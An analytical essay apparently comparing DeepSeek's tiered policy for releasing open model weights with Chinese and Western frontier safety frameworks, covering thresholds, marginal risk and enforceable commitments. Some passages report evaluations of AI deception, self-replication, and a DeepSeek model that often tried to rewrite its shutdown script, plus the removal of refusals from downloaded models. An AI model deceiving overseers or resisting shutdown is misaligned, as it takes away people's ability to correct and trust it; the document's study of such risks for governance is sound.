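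Liability could supply some of the missing pressure, but Tse and colleagues treat this as an open question. Suppose a company publishes a model, a stranger in another country removes its refusals and uploads the new version to a platform, and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital. The criminal is plainly responsible, but it is much less clear whether the hospital could also claim against the stranger, the platform or the original developer. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many hands and several jurisdictions, which makes it harder to establish who is accountable.

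European rules partly address this problem. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its legal provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing a model's refusals might meet that test. But the rule does little to help the hospital if the person who made the changes is anonymous or has no money, and it may reduce the original developer's share of the responsibility. A developer that expects to pay nothing for what others do with its weights has less reason to choose a low threshold.

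## DeepSeek's release tiers

Because there is no agreed scale of danger, DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 requires the company to compare each new model with the most capable models already available. The company then places the model in one of three tiers, L1 to L3. The higher the tier, the more DeepSeek has to do before it may publish the weights.

DeepSeek posted a twelve-page summary of the policy in its website's Transparency Center on the evening of 3 December. The file was gone by the next day, according to Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which relied on copies users had saved. Guancha does not give a reason. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy or taken the file down to correct it.

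### What DeepSeek tests, and for which channel

DeepSeek publishes model weights for anyone to download and also runs models on its own servers for users of its website or API. Each type of release has its own risk assessment and, as ChinaTechNews reports, its own approval, so a model that DeepSeek has cleared for its website does not automatically qualify for download.

The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, 程 explains, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. For cyberattacks, testers might first tell a model to break into a practice network and give it every help. They might then set it a routine maintenance job that would be quicker to finish by breaking in, and see whether it does so. To test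 the safeguards, they might pose as criminals and try to get attack code past the filters.

DeepSeek tests every candidate for open release with its hosted filters switched off, because a downloaded model does not have them. According to Beijing News's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026), the aim is to test each model roughly as outsiders will receive it.

A determined outsider can also train away the model's refusals, so Tse and colleagues want testers to do the same. If DeepSeek only switches off its filters, its tests will miss the modified versions that people may have made within a week of release.

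DeepSeek combines the results with a risk model, an account of the steps by which an ability could lead to harm. For each harm, it records the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk. It repeats its assessments at key stages such as training, deployment and major updates. If a safety score drops or fluctuates unexpectedly, the company looks for the cause and may change the training data, the training strategy or its detection methods.

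### Being able to deceive and tending to deceive

DeepSeek distinguishes a model's ability to do something from its propensity to do it. 刘 reports that the company gives deception as an example.

Suppose testers tell two models to mislead an auditor, and each succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts. The testers then give both models an ordinary bookkeeping task in which lying would hide a mistake, but don't tell them to lie. One model lies in 2 of 100 runs and the other in 40. The models are equally able to deceive, but a company could hardly trust its books to the one that lied 40 times.

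How much propensity matters depends on where the threat comes from. A criminal who wants attack code supplies the intention, so the main concern is whether the model can write the code and whether it refuses. Loss of control can happen without a malicious user, and the behaviours DeepSeek lists under it include deception, self-replication, seeking power and resisting changes to set goals. A model that could do all of these but never did would be much less worrying than one that did them unprompted. Concordia AI measured propensity by counting how often a DeepSeek model without guardrails tried to rewrite its shutdown script, and measured the effect of the safeguards by how much that rate fell when guardrails were on.

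A low propensity for harmful behavior such as deception is less reassuring in an open-weight model than in a hosted one, because anyone who downloads the model can change its tendencies. Shanghai AI Lab's experiments with contaminated training data suggest that this can happen even by accident. A low rate of deception measured before release therefore applies only to unmodified copies.

### The tiers and their conditions

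DeepSeek compares a new model with two groups of existing models, called reference models. The first group is the strongest models that anyone can download. The second is the world's leading closed models, which their developers offer only through controlled interfaces.

| Tier in a risk area | How the new model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment, which includes tests without hosted safeguards |
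| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | DeepSeek carries out a red-line analysis, strictly applies its safeguards with a preference for those that still work after release, tests without hosted safeguards and considers a staged release; the ethics committee explicitly approves |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis shows a safety margin, DeepSeek documents that margin internally, and the ethics committee approves |

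Press accounts differ on whether DeepSeek compares models by ability or by risk. Yicai Global refers to a model's capabilities and Guancha to its benchmark performance, while 程 describes an L1 model as one that poses less risk than the strongest open-weight model. A model with modest hacking skills and unusually weak refusals would be L1 by ability but might be L2 by risk. DeepSeek more likely compares ability, because it can run the same benchmark on a rival's model much more easily than it can estimate the harm that model might cause.

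It makes sense to use two groups of reference models, open and closed, because criminals have different access to each. They can already download open models and use them unobserved, but can reach closed models only through a service that screens requests and can ban them. An L2 model would give them new help they could download, although they might have got similar help by tricking a hosted service. An L3 model would give them the most dangerous abilities on the market, and no company would be able to intervene.

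From L2 upwards, DeepSeek has to consider red lines, which are outcomes that must never happen. Guancha reports that DeepSeek follows version 2.0 of the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI framework and uses five red lines across the four areas. One area must therefore have two, most likely the one that combines chemical and biological harm. The analysis covers the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. A downloadable model can run on any computer, so an assessor cannot rely on restrictions in the deployment environment to offset a dangerous ability. DeepSeek does not include societal resilience, which Tse and colleagues add as a fourth dimension, so it has one fewer argument for calling a capable model safe.

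The tiers determine how much analysis DeepSeek does, whereas the framework's green, yellow and red zones describe the result, so the two do not correspond. If even the best models were harmless in some area, a new model could be both L3 and green. A more troubling mismatch is a model that is L1 but yellow. Most models in Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 tests were already yellow for persuasion. A new model slightly less persuasive than the best open one would be L1 in that area, and DeepSeek could publish it after a routine assessment, although the framework would call for stronger safeguards and authorisation.

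Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards, and the safety margin is the distance between that risk and a red line. At L2, DeepSeek may publish the model's weights if it meets the conditions and does not find the residual risk unacceptable. The burden of proof changes at L3, where DeepSeek may publish the weights only if the analysis shows a safety margin.

According to ChinaTechNews, experts must judge how large the margin needs to be, and 程 counts quantifying it among the industry's unsolved problems. The red lines are described in words, so there is no unit for measuring how far a model is from them. An analyst can still argue that a margin exists by identifying a step the model cannot perform. For example, a model might help design a dangerous genetic sequence but fail almost every test of turning the design into a working disease agent, even after testers have trained it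 on the subject. That would be good evidence of a margin. If the model passed half of those tests, the argument would be much weaker, because the weights will still be public in three years, when users may have better tools.

DeepSeek will not go ahead with a release if it judges the residual risk unacceptable. Its options then include pausing the release, switching to another version of the model or removing the dangerous capabilities, as ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports. The special rule for L3 restricts only the publication of weights. DeepSeek could still offer an L3 model on its own servers if the separate assessment for that channel allowed it.

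### An example with invented scores

The scores in this table are invented. They run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a greater dangerous ability.

| Risk area | New DeepSeek model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 71 | 64 | 78 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 38 | 52 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 66 | 66 | 81 | L2 |
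| Loss of control | 59 | 47 | 58 | L3 |

DeepSeek sets the tier separately in each area, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also reports. The new model's loss of control score puts it in L3 by a single point. In manipulation, matching the strongest open model is enough for L2. An overall ranking would place the new model well behind the frontier, since its average is 58.5 and the closed models' average is about 72.

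L3 governs the release. ChinaTechNews reports that the strictest barrier applies to a model that matches the leading closed models in any one area. The rule could hardly work otherwise, because the download contains all of the model's abilities and DeepSeek cannot release some while withholding others.

DeepSeek would need red-line analyses for cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and the loss-of-control analysis would have to show a documented margin. If it did not, the company could retrain the model to make it worse at copying itself, which might lower its loss-of-control score from 59 to 55. The model would then be L2 both in that area and overall, so DeepSeek could release it with the committee's approval and the other L2 safeguards.

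DeepSeek could also wait. Suppose by spring a rival has launched a closed model that scores 68 for loss of control, and another company has released an open-weight model that scores 60. DeepSeek's original model, still at 59, would now be L1 in that area without having become any safer.

Real comparisons would be less clear, because each area needs several tests and a model may score above the reference on some and below it on others. Someone would have to decide which results count. The closed models are also hard to measure from outside, since testers usually reach them through an interface with its filters on. Refusals could lower their scores and therefore the threshold for L3, though this would be safer than setting the threshold too high.

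### The marginal-risk argument

The tiers reflect an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

If criminals can already download an equally capable model, the two amounts on the right are almost the same. Withholding the new model would then deprive legitimate users of it and barely hinder criminals. This is a good reason to examine an L1 model less closely than one that would give attackers a new ability.

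But a new model can carry marginal risk even if it is only as capable as existing ones. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year with an existing open model and succeed three times. A new model has the same test scores but runs on an ordinary laptop, while the old one needs expensive servers. If attempts triple and the success rate stays the same, the new model adds six successful attacks a year. Weaker refusals or better instructions could have a similar effect, and comparing benchmark scores alone would not reveal any of these effects.

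A company that counts only the additional harm from a release should count benefits the same way. DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up research, support innovation and help defenders. If an equally capable model is already public, a second one will usually add less to each of these than the first did.

### Small steps and a rising baseline

Several small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 50 for cyberattack capability, and six releases over two years each raise the record by four points, to 74. Each company compares its model with the previous record and finds that it adds little, so nobody has to decide whether going from 50 to 74 was acceptable. If each release adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, the six together add six points, an increase the companies might have refused to accept in a single release.

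An L1 model is by definition weaker than the strongest open model, so releasing one cannot raise the capability record for open models. The record rises when DeepSeek publishes an L2 or L3 model, or when another developer publishes a stronger model under its own rules or under none. DeepSeek's policy requires a red-line analysis of its own record-breaking releases, but DeepSeek cannot control what other developers release. A model that would have been L2 in January can be L1 in June if a less careful rival has published something stronger. The least cautious of the capable developers can therefore set the capability level at which DeepSeek's routine treatment ends. Since nobody can recall published weights, that level will normally only rise.

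Competition makes this worse. If two companies each have an unpublished model that scores 60 when the best open model scores 50, each could argue that the other will publish anyway, so its own release will make no difference. If both publish, attackers gain ten points of ability, and neither company accepts responsibility. DeepSeek's tiers partly block this excuse because they compare a model with those already available. If DeepSeek is one of the two companies, its model is above L1 even if the rival publishes first, because matching the strongest open model is enough for L2. If the rival's model scored 61, however, DeepSeek's would drop to L1 once the rival published. The rule can therefore reward a company for letting a slightly stronger competitor publish first.

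Even a model that doesn't set a new record can add some risk. If only one dangerous model is available for download, a hosting platform can make it harder to find by removing it, but removing one of ten similar models from different companies achieves very little. Each additional model also raises the chance that at least one has refusals that are easy to remove.

DeepSeek seems to have recognized the problem, since its risk estimates must record a release's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one. This is better than assessing each release in isolation. But tracking the cumulative total restrains a developer only if some total would stop the next release, and DeepSeek's tiers depend on comparison with the reference models, regardless of that total.

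### Whether L1 models face an absolute test

Relative tiers have advantages over fixed thresholds. The industry shows no sign of agreeing on how much hacking skill is too much, but DeepSeek only has to run the same tests on two models. Some flaws in the tests also matter less because they affect both scores. For instance, if the answers to a set of security tasks have leaked onto the internet, both models may look more skilled than they are, but the comparison between them may still be roughly right.

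The tiers also adjust as models improve, because they compare each release with current models. A fixed cut-off that only the best models could reach in 2025 may be passed by every new model in 2027, and it will then no longer help DeepSeek decide which releases to examine more closely. Safety staff can still use a comparison with current models to identify the leading releases, which are the most likely to give attackers new capabilities.

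These are good reasons for using a comparison to decide how closely to examine a model, but weaker reasons for using it to decide whether the model is safe enough to publish. At L2 and L3, DeepSeek uses the comparison in the first way, since the result leads to an analysis against red lines that do not change when a competitor releases a model. At L1, DeepSeek relies almost entirely on the comparison to decide whether the model is safe enough to publish.

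Yicai Global reports that L1 models must still pass the applicable safety assessment, and DeepSeek tests them in all four areas without hosted safeguards if it plans to publish the weights. Its promise not to proceed when residual risk is unacceptable appears to cover every tier, so DeepSeek could in principle stop an L1 release because the model was too dangerous in absolute terms. But the red-line analysis only begins at L2, and the L1 assessment has no published pass mark. If the strongest open model were already too close to a red line, DeepSeek could release a slightly weaker model without the analysis most likely to reveal the danger.

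DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 trailed the best open-weight models in dangerous capabilities throughout Concordia AI's tests, so it would probably have been L1 in those areas if the policy had applied at the time. But it often tried to rewrite its shutdown script, and its safety scores fell sharply when testers adapted their attacks. These results do not prove that the model was close to a red line, but they are reasons to check, and a tier based on ability would not have required that check.

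DeepSeek could close much of this gap by running a red-line analysis on the strongest open-weight model whenever a new one takes the lead. It would have the weights, so it could test that model as thoroughly as its own. If that model was far from the red lines, DeepSeek would have good reason to treat weaker models as routine, as long as they were no easier to misuse and showed no worse tendencies. If it was too close to the red lines, DeepSeek could require a full analysis of any model near that level, including those in L1.

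## How the thresholds compare with those of Western developers

DeepSeek decides how closely to examine a new model by comparing it with its rivals. Most Western developers instead describe an ability that calls for extra safeguards, or a harm that a model must not help cause. The same model can therefore exceed one kind of threshold and fall well short of another.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three Western frameworks as they stood in July 2026: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025). Some of the wording may have changed since. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its policy, covers loss of control, which version 1.1 did not.

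### Four ways of drawing a limit

One way to set a threshold is to name the disaster it should prevent, as Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI do with their red lines. Meta also starts from outcomes, such as a cyberattack with large-scale casualties. It then identifies threat scenarios that could lead to those outcomes and assesses whether a model could "substantially contribute" to any of the scenarios. Meta argues that the disasters worth preventing change much less than the models do.

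The drawback is that linking a test result to a disaster takes a long chain of inference. Anterola and colleagues tried to do this for cyberattacks. They used an illustrative model to estimate that AI adds about $68 billion a year in harm through a public interface, but they chose many of the inputs themselves. Even their starting figure, the total damage from cybercrime, could be anywhere between $100 billion and $1 trillion. They gave no figure for biological attacks because there have been too few to base an estimate on.

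Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds mostly describe what a model can do. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber offence, for example, covers a model that automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Testers can look for that ability directly, but the harm it leads to depends on who uses the model and how well their victims are protected. Google DeepMind's thresholds cover both what a model can do and the harm that results. A model crosses its cyber threshold if its help with high-impact attacks causes "additional expected harm at severe scale", so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing DeepMind's. Anthropic put off defining a cyber threshold in version 2.2 of its framework and dropped the category in February 2026.

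A developer can also use a benchmark score as a threshold. Under xAI's August 2025 framework, a model is acceptable for release if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, which include requests for help with weapons. Anyone with the same questions can check the result. But the score measures refusals, and a little further training can remove those from an open-weight model.

Shanghai AI Lab's cut-offs in its test reports are also benchmark scores, but they measure ability. Its yellow line for CyBench, the set of security contest tasks, is a success rate above 40% with one attempt at each task. Meta names CyBench as a possible source of tasks for its first cyber offence trigger. That trigger is set at 75%, but it may well be the stricter of the two because Meta gives the model ten attempts at each task, counts one success as enough, and requires a high score in only one category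 of tasks. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeds on 13% of single attempts would reach 75% in ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). Real tasks vary, and a model often fails the same one every time, so the true equivalent is higher than 13%. A model that reaches Meta's trigger gets a provisional "high" rating, and Meta does not deploy it until harder tests are complete.

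DeepSeek decides a model's tier by comparing it with other models. Western developers also make some comparisons, but not to decide the tier. Meta evaluates a "reference class" of similar models to help it anticipate risks, and OpenAI uses the idea of marginal risk to take account of what other developers have released.

### The wording in two domains

| Document | Biological harm | AI research by AI |
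|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, 2.0 | Red line: an attack that threatens public safety or national security. Yellow line: signs such as skill at correcting faulty laboratory procedures | Part of loss of control; the laboratory tests for research "outside intended control" |
| DeepSeek | Comparison with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models | The same comparison, within loss of control, which includes self-improvement |
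| Anthropic, 3.2 | Lower: "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds". Upper: help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | "Double the rate of progress" in AI, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI, 2 | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known weapons. Critical: help an expert create a new threat, or do the whole job without people | Upper threshold: a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
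| Google DeepMind, 3.0 | Help for "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Meta, 2 | "Substantially contribute" to the spread of known weapons or the development of new ones | AI development outruns the company's ability to evaluate its models |

The lower Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds are much closer to the Chinese yellow line than to the red line, although they too can sound like points where a developer must stop. A model that crosses one of them gets stronger safeguards and is usually still released commercially. The red line is better compared with cases where safeguards cannot make the risk tolerable.

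### One model against every threshold

Suppose a developer finishes a model with these abilities:

- It finds 50% of the mistakes that testers plant in laboratory procedures. Human experts find about 38%.
- People who use it write laboratory plans that score 1.8 times as high as those of people without it.
- With the hosted filters off, it refuses only a third of dangerous questions about biology.
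- It has tripled the developer's rate of progress for a year, under the direction of the research staff.
- It shows no sign of deceiving testers, hiding goals or copying itself.
- A stronger open-weight model is already available in every risk area.

The results below are estimates, since nearly all these thresholds leave room for judgement.

| Threshold | Biological harm | AI research by AI |
|---|---|---|
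| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, yellow line | Probably crossed | Not crossed |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, red line | Not shown | Not shown |
| DeepSeek | L1, the lowest tier | L1, the lowest tier |
| Anthropic | Lower threshold probably crossed | Crossed |
| OpenAI | High probably crossed, as a precaution | Upper threshold not crossed |
| Google DeepMind | Uncertain | Probably crossed |
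| Meta | Uncertain | Depends on whether testing has kept up |

### Why biology trips the yellow line early

The Chinese yellow line for biology is likely to be among the first thresholds an improving model crosses, because skill in written tests can be enough. A model would cross it only slightly before Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds, and that gap depends on how strictly an assessor applies the line. In 2025, Shanghai AI Lab said only that it could not rule out a yellow rating.

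Anthropic and OpenAI have acted on similar doubts. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold because it could not rule this out. The model had raised scores in a trial of laboratory planning by a factor of 1.82. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. Differences between the models may explain some of this, but the thresholds also require different evidence.

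Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into stages and multiply the chances of success at each. In an example with invented numbers, an amateur group has a 20% chance of planning an attack properly, 10% of getting the material, 5% of producing a usable weapon and 10% of delivering it. Its overall chance of success is one in 10,000. If two such groups try each year and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people, the expected toll is two deaths a year.

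A model that raises the chance of good planning from 20% to 80% makes an attack four times as likely, which raises the expected toll from two to eight deaths a year. Many assessors would call that significant help, which is Anthropic's test. DeepMind's assessors would have to decide whether six more expected deaths a year amounts to harm at severe scale, and could reasonably say no. If the model also raised the chance of producing the weapon from 5% to 40%, the expected toll would reach 64, and the case that the model crosses DeepMind's threshold would be much stronger.

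Most current tests cover planning and some laboratory reasoning, which models already do well. Anterola and colleagues found no standard test that covers the whole path to an attack. They also warn against assuming the later stages will stay hard, because laboratory automation is reducing the need for physical skill and an attacker who fails by one route may have another.

DeepSeek's policy treats the test model most leniently, mainly because of its baseline. OpenAI measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a model can cross the threshold even if many others already have. DeepSeek compares a model with the strongest open-weight model available at the time. The test model falls below that baseline, so it would face only DeepSeek's ordinary safety assessment.

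If the model were instead the strongest in the world, DeepSeek's policy would be one of the strictest for open release. The model would be classed as L3, and DeepSeek could not publish the weights without showing a safety margin, even if the model's help with biology fell short of every Western threshold.

### Why fast AI research may trip no Chinese line

Western developers mostly worry about how fast AI research moves, while Chinese documents focus mostly on who is directing it. 刘 reports that on 30 November, three days before DeepSeek published its policy, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed limiting how fast AI systems can improve their successors.

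A model whose effect grows gradually would reach Anthropic's threshold before OpenAI's upper one. Anthropic's requires only a doubling of the rate of progress, and the company can act when it expects a doubling, before a full year has passed. OpenAI's requires a fivefold rate but covers a shorter period, so the total gains are similar. Twice the normal rate for a year gives 24 months of progress in 12, a gain of 12 months. Five times the rate for three months gives 15 months of progress in three, also a gain of 12. Anterola and colleagues read "several months" as three and use this equivalence to propose a common threshold of five times the trend for at least three months.

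The test model has tripled the pace of progress, so it crosses Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. It would probably cross DeepMind's too, since "substantially accelerating" surely includes a tripling. A developer still has to show what caused the speed-up, because a company that hires twice as many researchers and buys twice as many chips may progress faster without any help from its models. Anthropic's threshold applies only if automation is a plausible cause.

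A model that speeds up AI research while staff remain in control would pass Shanghai AI Lab's test for uncontrolled AI research, because *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the laboratory's web page, describes the danger as research outside intended control. The laboratory's July 2025 finding that no model had crossed the test's yellow line therefore does not indicate how much those models were speeding up research.

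By contrast, a slower model that secretly worked towards its own goal would cross the Chinese yellow line. It would not cross the Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind thresholds in the table, because progress would not have accelerated. Those companies deal with deceptive models partly through other research and safeguards, but they do not consider whether a model is deceptive when deciding whether AI research has become too automated.

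Meta's framework covers automated research and loss of control better than the other Western frameworks. Under loss of control, it lists development that moves faster than evaluation, models whose behaviour in tests does not predict their behaviour in use, and models that disable or evade their monitors. It is also the closest Western framework to the Chinese approach, because it treats automated research as one route to losing control.

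The Chinese documents lack a speed threshold, which is a real weakness. If a developer's models produce a new generation every six weeks, its testers may not finish evaluating one model before the next arrives, even if the models are obedient. The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI framework could in principle cover this as passive loss of control, but the lab has no test for that. DeepSeek's category includes self-improvement, so its assessors could choose to consider speed, but its L1 rule would still treat the test model as routine.

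### How twelve frameworks scored in December 2025

Comparing individual thresholds does not show whether any of the frameworks is good enough. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI tried to answer this for twelve developers, none of them Chinese, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored each developer on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and governs the people involved. They also published the quotations and reasoning behind each score.

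Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 51%, so the companies could have avoided much of the weakness. The gap between the median and the combined score was widest in governance, at 20% against 75%. In risk analysis, which includes thresholds, the combined score was only 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but that methods for analysing AI risk may still have to be invented.

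Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The companies mostly used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them measurably. Stelling and colleagues also found that several developers measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

The scoring criteria build on an earlier proposal by a group that included Siméon Campos, one of the study's researchers, so a low score partly means that a company manages risk differently from how SaferAI would. The study measured whether a document contains a commitment, which is easier to judge than how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. Some of the frameworks have since changed. Meta's new version has a numerical trigger for cyber offence and names the officials who decide on deployment, which would probably raise its score. Anthropic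 has removed its cyber category, which would probably lower its score.

### The same criteria applied to the Chinese documents

Nobody is known to have scored the Chinese documents in this way. The ratings in the table are informal and too rough to give as percentages. They use the study's four headings, with risk tolerance used in place of risk analysis.

| Criterion | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, 2.0 | DeepSeek |
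|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Fairly strong: separate threat sources, and methods for tracing how a disaster could happen | Moderate: four fixed areas, with a risk model for each harm |
| Defining tolerable risk | Weak: verbal red lines without probabilities | Weak: a safety margin that experts judge |
| Treating risks | Moderate: measures for each zone, though many need a hosted model | Moderate: conditions for each tier, and tests without hosted filters |
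| Governance | Good advice that no company has to follow | Fairly strong on paper: a supervising committee, and separate teams for evaluation and release |

Only DeepSeek's framework can fairly be compared with the twelve, because it is the only company policy. It would probably score near the middle or somewhat above, and its governance would help it most. The main doubt about that governance is whether the committee is independent. 刘 reports that it includes members from product and operations as well as safety and legal teams, and that outside experts join only when the company thinks it necessary. The full policy, which is unpublished, might score higher.

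DeepSeek would very likely fall below 25% on risk tolerance, like the others, because it sets no fixed numerical limits, as ChinaTechNews notes. Its tiers would also attract the criticism about measuring risk relative to competitors, more strongly than most Western frameworks would, because its policy centres on that comparison.

The open-weight framework by Tse and colleagues would do no better on this criterion, because its limit depends on society's resilience, which has no overall measure.

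### Are the Chinese documents copies?

A critic could say that the Chinese frameworks merely copy Western ones, and their overall form supports this, since it came from the United States, as the Frontier Model Forum records. Shanghai AI Lab also relies heavily on tests from outside China, and DeepSeek's policy echoes the European Code of Practice.

Chinese developers did not copy the thresholds themselves from Western frameworks. None of the Western frameworks compared here uses a competitor's model to decide a new model's tier. A developer copying Anthropic or OpenAI would also have adopted their thresholds for the speed of AI research, which are among the most specific in the field. The Chinese documents instead treat AI research as a question of control, and they cover large-scale manipulation, which Anthropic and OpenAI leave to other policies.

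Open weights explain part of the difference, but Meta also treats open release separately. It tests a model more rigorously if it may publish the weights, and its testers train the model further in dangerous subjects to find the most it could do. DeepSeek is known only to test with its hosted service's filters switched off, and it would have done better to follow Meta's approach more closely.

### Are they vaguer?

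The Chinese red lines are looser than the Western originals. OpenAI's High threshold for biology specifies the user (a novice), the product (a known threat) and the baseline (tools from 2021), while the Chinese red line specifies only the severity of the attack. Two assessors could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether it matters that a graduate student, rather than a state laboratory, could use the model. The Chinese documents also lack the numerical thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI set for AI research.

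Western thresholds are no more precise than a yellow line when they rely on words like "significantly", "meaningful" and "substantially", and these words decide most cases. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* says that "meaningful uplift", a common phrase in biological thresholds, cannot be enforced consistently without a number. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that, under its own wording, it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the lower threshold. It added that "many models already" give significant help if the upper threshold is read literally, and that it would probably revise the text.

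In some places the Chinese documents are more exact. Shanghai AI Lab published the cut-off for each of its cyber tests, whereas Anthropic's current policy does not fix in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed its biological thresholds, and instead calls for a convincing argument at the time. DeepSeek's tiers are also fairly exact about how models rank, since an outsider can run the same test on two models and see which does better. They are not exact at L3, where the company has to judge a safety margin.

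Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI could remove much of the vagueness without inventing a probability by stating, for each yellow line, which attacker they have in mind and what that attacker could already do without the model. Their E-T-C analysis already requires assessors to choose an attacker in each case. Publishing these details would let two laboratories testing the same model judge it against the same assumptions.

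## What the documents promise, and who can enforce the promises

A threshold restrains a developer only if the developer has committed to act when a model reaches it. Of the organisations behind the Chinese documents, only DeepSeek has published such commitments about its own models, and no Chinese law sets a penalty for breaking them. European law comes closer to enforcing such commitments, and it can apply to Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU.

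### Four tests of a commitment

A commitment needs a named party, a stated trigger, a required action, and someone outside the decision who can tell whether the party acted. The statement "Developers should take the risk of cyberattacks seriously" includes none of these. A company would meet all four requirements by promising to publish each model's score on a particular set of hacking tasks and not to publish the weights of any model that solves more than 20% of them.

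"Should" usually introduces advice and "will" a promise. The verb is a less reliable guide in translation, because Chinese national standards use 应 for a requirement and 宜 for a recommendation, and either can be translated as "should". DeepSeek's rule for its top tier, as 程 reports it, uses 不得 ("must not").

A promise can also be firmly worded but impossible to break. DeepSeek has to consider a staged release for a model in the middle tier, but it would meet that requirement even if the committee discussed the idea briefly and then published everything at once. Its promise to publish technical reports "where appropriate" has the same weakness, since the company decides what is appropriate.

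### The guidance documents

The two frameworks that Concordia AI wrote with partners attach a reasonably clear action to each risk zone. But both address developers in general, so they don't commit any named developer on the five matters that a serious promise would cover: halting development or release, protecting weights, outside assessment, disclosure and internal oversight.

DeepSeek has committed to part of this advice by adopting the Shanghai AI Lab framework's red lines, but Z.AI has made no such commitment to the framework it helped write.

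### DeepSeek's promises

| Matter | Trigger | Required action | Who can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting release | Unacceptable residual risk, or a top-tier model without a safety margin | Do not go ahead with the release | Anyone can see a release, but only the company sees the record of the margin |
| Halting development | None known | None known | Nobody |
| Protecting weights | None needed: the duty is continuous | Protect models and infrastructure against theft and unauthorised access or release | The company, unless a theft becomes public |
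| Outside assessment | None known | None known; the company may invite outside experts | Nobody |
| Disclosure | Every release of a general-purpose model | Publish a model card with a statement about the evaluation | Anyone |
| Internal oversight | Open release of a model in the middle or top tier | Obtain the ethics committee's approval | Staff, unless the company publishes the decision |

DeepSeek's promise to halt is narrower than Shanghai AI Lab's advice, because none of the responses to unacceptable risk listed by ifeng Tech would stop development. DeepSeek could keep training a model it had judged too dangerous to publish, and its staff could keep using it.

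Withholding a model for safety reasons makes the security of its weights more important. When DeepSeek published every leading model, a thief gained at most a few months' head start. A withheld model is valuable to a thief because nobody can download it. According to 程, DeepSeek will apply network security protection, but it is not known to have named a standard that this protection must meet. The template that METR (2025) drew up from the EU's Code of Practice is more specific and includes encrypting unreleased weights, limiting unmonitored staff access and guarding against insiders. A developer can skip these steps for a model weaker than one anybody can already download, which is sensible because stealing it gains an attacker little.

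DeepSeek has done more on outside assessment than it is known to have promised. It commissioned an assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 and, as Concordia AI explains, agreed the fee in advance, independently of the results. A fixed fee removes one reason for an assessor to please the client, though the assessor may still want to win the next contract. DeepSeek is not known to have promised to do the same for its next model.

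DeepSeek also relies on promises from its users. Its licence and acceptable use terms cover the harms in its policy, so anyone who uses a downloaded model for a cyberattack breaches them. DeepSeek then has grounds to sue, if it can identify the attacker. A licence is far more useful against a company that sells a product built on the model than against a criminal with a private copy.

### The statement in the model card

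DeepSeek's clearest commitment concerns model cards, short documents that describe a model to its users. 程 reports that DeepSeek will publish one with every general-purpose model. The card or the accompanying technical report has to cover at least:

- the model's name, version, release date and provider;
- its architecture, the kinds of input and output it handles, its context length (how much text it can take in at once) and its number of parameters;
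- how people can get it, and on what licence terms;
- its intended uses and known limitations;
- the training data, and how the company handled personal information in it;
- a statement that DeepSeek has evaluated the model under the policy, with the risk areas covered, a summary of the results (including any from outside evaluators), the main conclusions and the reasons for the decision to release.

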